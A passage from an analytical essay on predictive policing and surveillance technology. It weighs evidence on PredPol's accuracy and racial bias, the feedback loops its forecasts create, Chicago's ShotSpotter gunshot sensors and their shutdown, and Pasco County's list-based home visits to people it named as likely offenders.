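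Results in other cities vary. The R Street Institute notes that when Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% and 9% there and rose in the other zones. The zones may have differed in other ways, though. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two randomised trials of other forecasting models. The trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, produced no evidence that crime fell. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in short-lived hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, which suggests that patrols can deter crime without many arrests. A simple moving average of each block's past crime captured more crime in Pittsburgh than a self-exciting model did.

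The best evidence that PredPol itself deterred crime comes from Jabri's study of an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million people. In November 2019 the police there added home and commercial burglary to the crimes that the program forecast, which changed the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to anyone, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones they never saw. Delivering the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, and Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to nearby areas. A second method, which compared boxes just above the cut-off with boxes just below it, also found a reduction.

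### Plainfield checks the forecasts

Officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000, almost never went to the boxes, so the forecasts could be checked with little risk that patrols had deterred the predicted crimes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports. Fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime. The Markup's companion piece, *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), gives hit rates of 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

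The hit rate was low largely because the program produced so many boxes. Plainfield received 80 predictions a day, but in nearly ten months its residents and police reported only 336 crimes of the types the program forecast. Even if each crime had fallen in a separate box, the hit rate would have been about 1.4%. The program predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. The Markup considers that figure less useful because the software was supposed to direct officers, and an officer who followed it would have visited more than 230 boxes for every match.

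The police seem to have been unimpressed too. Captain David Guarino told The Markup he did not believe the department had used the program "that often, if at all", though it had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that officers thought their own experience led to similar predictions. Criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders and approved of its ideas, said false forecasts can do worse than waste time, because bad things can happen where police go.

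### Who lives in the boxes

Brantingham and colleagues examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, and total arrests in each division did not rise. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, which the researchers attribute to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per crime were similar under both methods in two divisions, but in Foothill they were lower on algorithm days (8.5%, compared with 14.9% on analyst days).

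This offers little reassurance to residents of those boxes. The trial compared two ways of choosing boxes, so it could not show whether arrests were biased under both, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Jabri compared boxes that officers received with boxes they did not, and found that the patrols widened the racial gap in arrests. For serious violent crime, the gap widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. Jabri found weaker evidence that police arrested more Black people in traffic incidents.

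The Markup and Gizmodo analysed the locations of 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to early 2021. In 32 of the 38, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a higher proportion of low-income households. In 20 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that got fewer predictions than the median area, or none, but this was true of most Black residents in only four. One part of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, got an average of 19 predictions a day for nearly two years. PredPol said the police department had set up too many shifts.

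The pattern varied widely between jurisdictions, and in the typical one the correlation between an area's predictions and its share of Black residents was weak, at 0.16. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern, in some cases because the boxes fell on shopping-centre car parks in richer, whiter areas. The investigation did not establish whether the most targeted areas had more boxes than their crime rates would justify. Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that these areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. If so, removing the boxes might take protection away from people who had asked for it.

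In 2018, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis, the company's program would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team found a way to narrow the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said that the company did not adopt it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". That is reasonable, but PredPol did not send the study to the police departments that were its customers, so they and their residents could not decide whether they agreed.

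### When patrols produce the records

MacDonald's defence depends on where the crime records come from. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The American Mathematical Society reports that the simulated patrols targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When Lum and Isaac added arrests in the places the algorithm chose, they found a feedback loop.

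In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain mathematically how this happens. Their model has two neighbouring districts, A and B, and one officer who visits one of them each day. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

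Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. While the two colours are equally common, B gains balls 1.1 times as fast as A, which reflects the true difference. But when B has 60% of the balls, it also gets 60% of the visits and gains an average of 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 balls a day, against 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 for A. In the new records, B appears to have 65% more crime than A, although the real difference is 10%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the visits.

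With rates this close, B will take nearly four centuries to reach 65% of the visits if both districts start with ten balls and the urn follows its average path. Early luck matters much more within any realistic period. If the districts have identical crime rates and start with one ball each, every long-run split of the visits is equally likely, so one district could get most of the patrols by chance alone. The loop can also run much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. In simulations based on Oakland drug data, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the same district.

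Ensign and colleagues correct for this by leaving some discovered crimes out of the forecast data. If B gets 60% of the visits, the police leave out 60% of the crimes officers discover there and 40% of those they discover in A. The records then grow by an average of 0.0264 balls a day for B and 0.024 for A, which restores the true ratio of 1.1. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input data in a similar way, the simulated patrols fluctuated around the correct split. A city could do this without access to the vendor's code, although it might struggle to explain to people in B why it was leaving most of the crime officers found there out of the forecast.

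Calls from the public weaken the loop, because people can report a crime in a district that no officer has visited. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example, the urn model gives A 46.4% of the visits, when its fair share is 47.6%. The distortion is small, but this calculation assumes that reports perfectly reflect crime and that patrols do not affect reports. So the loop seems a serious danger for drug offences, which police mostly find themselves, and a milder one for burglary, which victims usually report. Patrols that deter burglary would even lower a block's score.

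PredPol made a similar point in reply to Lum and Isaac. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald said the company did not forecast drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". The company also said it did not use arrest data. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data were a version of the police's crime reports. That does not fully answer the objection, since police often record a drug offence only because an officer went looking for it. But some departments did not follow PredPol's advice. The Markup counted nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said police agencies decide for themselves how to use the software.

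Forecasts based only on victims' reports can still be unfair, because people in some districts report more of the crime they suffer. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on the simulated reports and had it choose 50 hot spots a day. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, and on average the model found only about a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it found about a quarter too many. A place in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

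Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate can partly correct for unreported crime. Akpinar and colleagues found that this gave most districts about the right number of hot spots but often put them in the wrong places, because the survey was too coarse to show how much crime had gone unreported in each grid square. Most cities do not even have reporting rates for each district. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a study of Baltimore, applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and acknowledges that different rates would affect the results. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, but cautions that an unusual pattern does not show how much crime went unreported.

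The Markup notes that a 2012 federal report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims in the United States were more likely to go to the police than white and richer ones, so poor or Black neighbourhoods do not always report less crime. Police who rely on forecasts based on reports might therefore send too many patrols to some of these neighbourhoods, relative to their actual crime, and too few to others. MacDonald may be right that residents' calls produced the boxes, but someone who reports a stolen car is not necessarily asking for weeks of patrols.

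### Los Angeles stops and Santa Cruz bans the software

Residents of Los Angeles knew little about this while officers were using the boxes. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, asked the police for records about PredPol and about LASER, a separate programme that also scored individuals. In 2018 it sued for them under California's public records law. It published a critical report that year and took its complaints to public meetings of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department. The commission then asked its inspector general to review both programmes.

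In a review published in March 2019, the inspector general could not establish whether PredPol had reduced crime, partly because the data on officers' visits were unreliable. The Markup reported that, according to the logs, officers spent less than a minute at most locations and more than an hour at some. During the original trial, the average visit lasted about 20 minutes. Residents who learned that their block was in a box might therefore still not know whether it had received meaningful extra policing.

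The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The police chief, Michel Moore, cited the financial strain of the pandemic, while campaigners credited their own pressure. Both explanations may be partly true, since a program with no proven benefit and many opponents is easy to cut. But by citing cost, the department avoided saying whether the boxes had been inaccurate or unfair.

The public got its first broad look at the boxes by accident. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to PredPol's online storage, which had no password. Gizmodo found predictions there for dozens of departments and first downloaded them in June 2020, after Los Angeles had given up the program. The reporters also made more than 100 public records requests for data on arrests, stops and officers' visits to the boxes, but most agencies refused to provide any, so outsiders could seldom tell whether officers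 had gone where the program directed them.

Santa Cruz, California, went further than Los Angeles and became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police had been among the first to try PredPol, in 2011, and the company was based there. A new police chief, Andy Mills, suspended the program in 2017. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, the city council voted unanimously for the ban, which also covered facial recognition. Supporters argued that the software would reinforce racial bias in policing, and Mills also backed the ban. The ordinance lets the council approve a tool later if it finds that the tool would protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias.

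Santa Cruz's ban required elected councillors to take public responsibility for the decision, which Los Angeles's budget cut did not. But the ban is poor evidence of what most residents thought, and surveys of people in heavily patrolled places are a better guide. The ban also did not end selective deployment, because officers still have to choose which streets to patrol. Their judgement may draw on the same history of reports and arrests that worried the council.

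### After PredPol

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and began to sell itself as a broader system for managing patrols. In 2022 it offered San Ramon, California, three packages, and only the most expensive included automated guidance on where to patrol. San Ramon bought the cheapest package, which did not include that guidance. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

Some cities use crime maps to guide work other than police patrols. Newark's risk terrain model showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. According to The Markup, a local housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Residents may accept this more easily than a forecast box for patrol cars, because they benefit from a new green space even if the forecast is wrong.

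Geolitica's engineers and customers went to SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter gunshot sensors. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting program, in 2018, and in 2025 it was still selling ResourceRouter, a tool that directs patrols to places it rates as high-risk. The company said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. Geolitica did not announce the closure or the transfer of its customers on its website, so residents had no easy way to learn whose software was now directing their police.

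## Chicago: gunshot sensors in some police districts and not others

SoundThinking, the company that took on Geolitica's customers, is best known for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that picks up gunfire and alerts the police. ShotSpotter does not predict anything, but it drew many of the same complaints as patrol forecasts because Chicago bought it for only 12 of its 22 police districts and the company kept the microphones' locations secret.

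### From a bang to a patrol car

Cities typically have 20 to 25 of the microphones per square mile, or about one every 1,100 feet, according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*. When at least three pick up a loud, sharp sound, the software compares the arrival times to work out where it came from. Sound travels about 1,100 feet a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source was about 550 feet closer to the first. All the places where that is true form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the source lies where the curves cross. More microphones help correct errors. *Firearm Acoustic Detection in Hartford, Connecticut* says the system can locate gunfire to within 25 metres (about 80 feet).

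The software also judges whether the noise resembles a gunshot. If it does, a reviewer at the company listens to the recording and tries to rule out fireworks and other bangs, usually within 45 seconds. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a police analyst then passed the alert to the city's emergency dispatchers, who sent a car with the same priority as a gun crime in progress. The officers often knew little more than the location of a suspicious bang.

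### Which districts had the sensors

Chicago first tried gunshot detection in 2003 but later judged it too expensive and ineffective. In 2012 the police installed ShotSpotter in parts of four districts. The city signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018 to cover about 100 square miles. By May 2021 the 2nd through 11th, 15th and 25th districts had sensors, all on the South and West Sides. Chicago awarded the contract without holding its own competition, using a city rule that let it adopt an agreement the company had already made with Louisville, Kentucky.

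The rollout concentrated on high-crime neighbourhoods, according to Undark's *In some cities, second thoughts about gunshot detection sensors* (2024). Local officials usually ask for ShotSpotter sensors in the areas they think have the highest risk of gun violence, and these areas are often disproportionately Black and Latino.

In Chicago the sensors covered over 80% of Black residents and over 70% of Latino residents, according to Goodwin, a campaigner against the system. But the South and West Sides have also had the vast majority of the city's murders for decades, as WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) points out. Supporters and opponents could therefore both cite the sensors' locations in the later dispute.

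### What officers found when they arrived

The inspector general examined 50,176 alerts that sent officers out between January 2020 and May 2021, or about 97 a day. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. For most of the rest, officers entered a catch-all code for miscellaneous police work.

Based on these figures, the share of alerts triggered by real gunfire could be anywhere from roughly 10% to nearly 100%. Police may find no evidence of a real shooting because the gunman can drive away before they arrive and a revolver leaves no casings on the ground. Witnesses are often missing too, and the inspector general cites research from Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents led to a 911 call. A resident who sees officers searching an alley usually cannot tell whether anyone fired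 a gun there. The inspector general concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value to the police.

Officers' reports linked stops directly to only 1,056 alerts (2.1%), although poor record-keeping means some others were missed. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts. They patted someone down after 825 of the alerts and recovered a gun after 152. In one case, officers responding to an alert for a single shot stopped a man walking out from the side of a building. They found no gun but arrested him for a small amount of crack cocaine.

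Past alerts also influenced some stops that officers made without a recent alert. The inspector general sampled 72 of another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share an alert's reference number. In ten of the 72, officers cited the area's frequent alerts as part of their reason for the stop or for what they did during it. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. In another, a pedestrian had sworn at officers and had something heavy in his pocket. The officers wrote that "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby had helped convince them it might be a gun, but they found no weapon.

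If the sample was typical, there were about 190 such stops in 17 months. That is small for a city of Chicago's size, but it includes only stops for which officers wrote down the reason. The practice is troubling even if it is rare, because these officers used a count of alerts in a place as evidence about a person. Someone on an equally violent street without sensors could not come under suspicion this way.

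*The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) uses Chicago to argue that debates about a technology's errors can miss how it changes police behaviour. More accurate microphones would not stop an officer from treating everyone in a noisy area as a suspect. However, the National Institute of Justice reports that a federally funded evaluation found no more enforcement after alerts than after 911 calls. An alert may therefore be no more intrusive than a neighbour's call about gunfire, but it can bring police to many shootings that nobody would have phoned about. A St. Louis study cited by the inspector general found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% after the sensors arrived, even though 911 calls about shots fell by about 30%.

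### Faster to gunfire, slower to other emergencies

Piza, Mohler and colleagues carried out that evaluation in Kansas City and Chicago and published it as *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (2024). They describe it in Vital City as the largest study of the technology to date. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same shooting. This cut the total time police and ambulances took to respond and get a victim to hospital by almost 12%.

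Faster responses did not lead to fewer shootings. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared Chicago districts that received sensors in eleven phases with a weighted combination of places without them. It found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other serious gun crimes, although police recovered more guns.

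The sensors do not seem to have helped detectives much either. In the area of Kansas City with sensors, police were 15% more likely to classify reports of gunfire as unfounded, and researchers found no significant effect on how often police collected evidence or solved cases. The inspector general also cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

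Supporters have a more promising argument, which is that the system helps gunshot victims survive. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that the system saved about 85 gunshot victims a year, equal to about an eighth of Chicago's 692 fatal shootings in 2020. Reaching victims sooner plausibly saves some of them, and Connealy and colleagues could have missed a modest effect. But if the sensors had saved 85 people a year, the number of fatal shootings would probably have shown some sign of it.

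Sending officers to about 97 alerts a day leaves fewer of them for other emergencies. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) used ShotSpotter's gradual rollout across Chicago's districts to measure this effect. Once a district had ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to 911 calls, officers took 13% longer to arrive, and the calls were less likely to end in an arrest. The researchers, quoted in *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?* (Vogel, 2024), put the delays at one minute and nearly two minutes. The *Journal of Human Resources* published the study in 2026.

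Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, which let researchers look for the reverse effect. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police responded an average of 4.2 minutes faster to the most urgent calls not involving gunshots in areas that had lost their sensors. SoundThinking objects that response times also improved elsewhere in the city and that the study compares a summer with a winter.

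The first objection is right, but the company's own monthly figures still show a change that needs explaining. On average, areas with sensors were about 0.7 minutes slower than the rest of the city in the six months before the shutdown and 1.7 minutes faster in the five months from October, a relative gain of about 2.4 minutes. Most of the gain appeared only in December, which supports the company's seasonal explanation, but one winter of data is not enough to confirm it or rule it out. The result is at least consistent with the findings of Topper and Ferrazares, who did not rely on the shutdown.

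### The city switches the sensors off

*Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) recounts that opposition to ShotSpotter grew after March 2021, when police responding to an alert killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo. The community advocates Patel interviewed for *The Costs of Technology* were most concerned about heavy policing of mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods and prosecutors' use of alerts as evidence in court. Goodwin argues that these communities want safety but would gain more from long-term investment than from police technology.

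Brandon Johnson promised during his campaign for mayor to end the contract, and did so in September 2024. He said the city had spent $100 million on "walkie-talkies on a stick", according to Hecke's *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology* (2026). Johnson's police superintendent and two thirds of the City Council opposed the shutdown, according to Hecke's *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* (2026).

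Supporters of the sensors could point to cases like one in August 2024, a month before the shutdown, when an alert led officers to a murder scene on the West Side. Nobody had phoned the police about the gunfire. Families who live with such shootings could see ending the contract as abandonment. Like digging up whole blocks in Flint, Johnson's decision meant equal treatment, but he achieved it by taking the sensors away from the districts that had them.

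Killings did not surge after the sensors were removed, as some people had feared they would. In 2025 homicides fell by about 29% across Chicago and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that had lost their sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Many other things affect the murder rate, so the drop does not show that the sensors had been useless, but it makes it hard to argue that removing them caused a disaster.

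The city sought a replacement, and nine companies, including SoundThinking, submitted bids. In November 2025 an official told the council that her team had reviewed the bids and made a recommendation. *Nearly a year later, Chicago still hasn't chosen a ShotSpotter successor* (Buganski, 2026) reported that the city had still not chosen a company by June 2026, when families affected by gun violence demanded action. Johnson's allies on the council questioned whether Chicago needed gunshot detection at all, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). The chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, told council members little about the process because the bids were confidential, so the decision was also opaque to residents who wanted sensors.

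On 20 October 2026 Roberts announced a trial of a new system in six South and West Side districts, all of which used to have ShotSpotter. No one from the administration came to that day's council hearing to answer questions. Council member Matthew O'Shea complained that the administration had not consulted the police.

Two weeks later almost 72% of voters supported a non-binding proposal to restart gunshot detection. The ballot question described it as technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected", and did not mention its cost, its errors or where the sensors would go. In a WTTW News poll of 1,108 adults in September, 69% thought a system would probably help police respond to gun violence faster, and 52% thought it would probably reduce gun crime. But 59% expected it to send police to places where nobody had fired a gun, and 52% expected more unjustified arrests.

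Black and Latino respondents, and people on the South, West and Southwest Sides, were more likely to support gunshot detection, and less worried about its side effects, than white respondents and people on the North and Northwest Sides. These findings are strong evidence against the claim that the covered neighbourhoods as a whole rejected the sensors. They do not show that residents who objected to being stopped were wrong, since even a popular system can treat some people badly.

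In November Roberts halted the planned trial after council members protested, and said the city would test products from several companies instead of one. Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reports that the trial could begin in early 2027 and may include software that scans camera footage for visible guns. On 18 November the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

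### Is it fair to put sensors where the shootings are?

Supporters can argue that Chicago put its sensors where people were most likely to get shot. This justifies the unequal coverage only if shootings are concentrated in the covered districts, the sensors help the people who live there, the burdens are acceptable, and need is a fair basis for deciding who gets the service.

Murder counts show well enough that shootings are concentrated on the South and West Sides, because few murders go unrecorded. Alert counts would be a much worse guide. In Washington, DC, in 2011, sensors recorded 6,668 gunshot events while police recorded 577 firearm assaults, according to *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016). Suppose two districts each have 1,000 incidents of gunfire a year and residents report 12% of them. If sensors in one district pick up 800, that district will seem to have nearly seven times as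 much gunfire as the other. A city that used alert counts to decide where to renew coverage would create a feedback loop.

The benefits are less certain. Officers reach gunfire sooner, and some wounded people may survive because of it, but the best study in Chicago found no reduction in shootings. The slower responses to 911 calls also occur in the districts with sensors. A family in Englewood, on the South Side, may wait almost two minutes longer for help with a break-in because officers are checking alerts, a delay that families on the North Side don't face.

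Police rules partly determine whether the burdens are acceptable. The city could have kept the sensors and told officers not to use an area's alert count as grounds for stopping or searching anyone. That would have addressed the inspector general's most troubling finding without taking the service away from people who wanted it. It would not have stopped officers who arrive at a supposed shooting from treating whoever they find as a suspect.

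Need is a good reason to give one district a service before another, as it was for replacing lead pipes in Flint. But gunshot sensors, unlike new pipes, can harm the people they are supposed to protect by leading police to search them, so residents should have a say in whether their district gets the sensors. The 2026 poll suggests that many would say yes, although it doesn't show opinion in each district. On this evidence the choice of districts seems defensible, and the stronger objection to ShotSpotter is that it may not have been worth the money and police time anywhere.

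### Should the sensor locations be secret?

Chicagoans could look up which police districts had sensors, but not where in those districts the microphones were. In February 2024, WIRED's *Here Are the Secret Locations of ShotSpotter Gunfire Sensors* used a leaked document to map 25,580 microphones around the world. Until then, ShotSpotter's maker had hidden the exact locations even from the police forces that paid for the service. The privacy group EPIC's *WIRED* (2024) reports that one of the group's legal fellows saw the leak as confirming that the surveillance falls disproportionately on communities of colour.

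SoundThinking says in WIRED's *We Tracked the Secret Police Microphones Hidden Everywhere* that it keeps sensor locations secret to protect people who allow sensors on their property and to prevent damage to the microphones. A shopkeeper with a sensor on the roof could reasonably fear retaliation from people who think the shop is helping the police. But the first reason does not apply to microphones on public street lights, which have no private host.

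Keeping the sensors' locations secret also does little to stop a determined vandal. *Listening in on the neighborhood* (computer.rip, 2024) describes visits to locations from the leaked data, where the sensors were plain beige boxes clamped to the arms of street lights. Someone who knows what the boxes look like could find them without a map. Losing one would probably not matter much, as long as enough others nearby could pick up the same shot.

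The company's reasons justify hiding private addresses, but not withholding all location data. Without that data, residents and researchers cannot check whether coverage matches where shootings happen, or whether some neighbourhoods have thinner coverage than the city has paid for. A city could publish the boundaries of the covered area and the number of sensors in each small area within it, and let an independent auditor see the exact coordinates. Residents would then know whether their street had coverage, and the shopkeeper's address would stay private.

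## Pasco County and Chicago: home visits to people on undisclosed lists

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, chose people by name and sent deputies to their homes, whereas Chicago's sensors sent police to the site of a noise, where they stopped whoever was nearby. In 2011, Chris Nocco became sheriff of the county, which has about 500,000 residents. He promised to use data to find likely offenders and "take them out" before they committed crimes. *Targeted*, a September 2020 investigation by the Tampa Bay Times, reported that since 2015 the office had listed 946 people and sent deputies on more than 12,500 checks. At least one in ten of those listed were under 18.

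### How residents got onto the list

The Pasco Sheriff's Office called its approach intelligence-led policing and the people on its main list "prolific offenders". Its *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018) gives the scoring rules. To qualify, a person needed at least two arrests for offences the office was focusing on, mainly burglary, vehicle theft and serious violence. The office then scored the person's arrests in the county over the past three years.

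| Points | Most serious charge in the arrest |
|---|---|
| 5 | Homicide, racketeering, human trafficking, or a violent crime with a gun |
| 4 | Another violent crime, or an armed or aggravated burglary or vehicle theft |
| 3 | Burglary or vehicle theft |
| 2 | Grand theft, most drug offences and some others |
| 1 | Anything else |

People suspected of an offence in the top four rows, but not arrested for it, got half the points. Active gang members got an extra 10%. Arrests counted even if prosecutors later dropped the charges. Scores also rose for missing a court date, violating probation or appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or witness. The manual calls these additions "moderated" but gives no figures for them, so even someone with a copy could not always work out a score.

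A 16-year-old arrested on two separate nights for breaking into cars, and suspected of a third break-in, would get 3 + 3 + 1.5 = 7.5 points. A man arrested once, for armed robbery, would get five points but would not qualify for the list. The office intended this because it wanted to find people who kept offending. It counted only the top charge from each arrest so that officers could not inflate the score by adding charges. Both choices are reasonable, but they favour listing teenagers who steal repeatedly over adults who have committed one much more serious crime.

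Analysts then chose 100 people from the ranking by hand. Four residents who later sued the sheriff pointed out in *Plaintiffs’ Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) that a list of fixed length will include people with less serious records whenever there are fewer serious offenders. The Alder Street patrol list had the same weakness, since the number of cars determined the cutoff. Analysts and commanders also picked "Top 5" offenders, whom they considered important in criminal networks, but the manual gave no criteria for choosing them.

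A separate list covered schoolchildren. The office matched school rolls with grades, attendance, police records and child-welfare records. A single D put a pupil's coursework "at risk", and a child who had been the victim of a personal crime was "off-track" in that category. In its manual, the office described the list as a way to offer pupils support, but also encouraged officers in schools to plan home visits.

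### Deputies at the door

The manual required deputies to see each prolific offender in person at least once a quarter, but they visited some families several times a week. Rio Wojtecki was 15 when he became a Top 5 target, almost a year after deputies arrested him for stealing motorised bicycles from carports. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020, although he already had a state probation officer. The sheriff's office said he was in a gang but would not disclose its evidence. He and his mother denied the claim.

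Dalanea Taylor had a much longer record, with 14 arrests before she turned 17. She left prison in March 2017 and, by her account, stayed out of trouble. Deputies kept visiting her for more than three years, asking about her friends and whether she was in a relationship. When a family friend asked them to ease off, they said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". The sheriff's office told the Tampa Bay Times that she stayed on the list because of her 55 past charges, and that people might have to go some time without offending before they came off it.

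The visits also burdened people who had no score. Deputies questioned a 25-year-old woman at the Dunkin' Donuts where she worked because they were looking for her boyfriend. Taylor swore that a friend she was staying with had threatened to throw her out if a deputy came again. Darlene Deegan, whose son was on the list, alleged that when curious neighbours came over, deputies told them to call the police if they saw him. Home visits, unlike patrols of a block, show neighbours which house the police are interested in.

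The programme could also add to the evidence against the people it listed. Deputies had a "zero-tolerance arrest policy" for prolific offenders, so a listed teenager could be arrested, and gain at least one more point, for something that might have earned another teenager a warning. Every check gave deputies another chance to notice an offence. People on the list could therefore find it hard to get off, even if they behaved no worse than people who had never been on it.

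### Citations for long grass

If a family would not answer questions, deputies looked for breaches of the county's property code. They fined Tammy Heilman, the mother of one target, $2,500 for keeping chickens in her back garden. They fined Deegan a total of $3,000 for missing house numbers, tall grass and building materials left out while she was putting up a fence. Deputies cited Robert Jones, the father of another target, for long grass, a missing mailbox number and a trailer. They later arrested him for missing a court hearing on a citation he said he had never received. He eventually moved his family out of the county.

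Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said his team would measure the grass with a tape measure when someone refused to cooperate. Rodgers was suing the sheriff's office, which described him as a disgruntled former employee, but the office's own records support his general account. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, quotes an email in which a deputy described the aim as getting people "to move away or go to prison". Another deputy's performance review listed his main achievement as helping to get people, mostly prolific offenders, evicted from thirteen addresses. Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the four residents and obtained these documents.

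The residents alleged that nearby homes also had long grass, trailers and missing mailbox numbers, and that deputies did not cite them. These allegations were never tested at trial. The sheriff's office answered that code enforcement was a normal and important part of its work. In its *Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed with an earlier finding that the residents bore some responsibility for each citation and that none was "plainly unjustified".

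Both sides could be right. The grass may have been too long, and officials might never have measured it if a son's name had not been on a list. Flint could at least give a household a relevant reason for digging next door first, because the neighbour's pipe was more likely to be lead. In Pasco the official reason for the fine applied equally to the house next door, and the list, which was the actual difference between the two houses, did not appear on the ticket. Paying the fine and cutting the grass would not address the cause of the visits.

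### The sheriff's defence

The checks drew on the theory of focused deterrence. In this approach, police tell a small group of repeat offenders that they are being watched, that their next offence will certainly be punished, and that help is available if they want to stop. Under the manual, deputies were to present "only two options": stop committing crimes, or face "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". The Pasco Sheriff's Office (2020) said in a July memo that the programme "provides needed resources".

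The main resource was a palm-sized card with the names and contact details of 20 local organisations, but half a dozen targets told reporters they had never received one. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the office's policies cite, called the programme a mixture of "junk science and bad policing". The office said Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, had helped it develop the scoring, but Ratcliffe said his part was limited to two or three days of training in 2013.

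The sheriff's office credited the programme with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019, but property crime fell at similar rates in the seven other largest police jurisdictions in the area. The office replied that many of those agencies also practised intelligence-led policing, though four of them told reporters they did not use algorithms to pick out offenders. Violent crime per resident rose by 8% in the sheriff's jurisdiction and fell by at least 14% in each of the other seven. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the visits, but they give little reason to think the visits worked.

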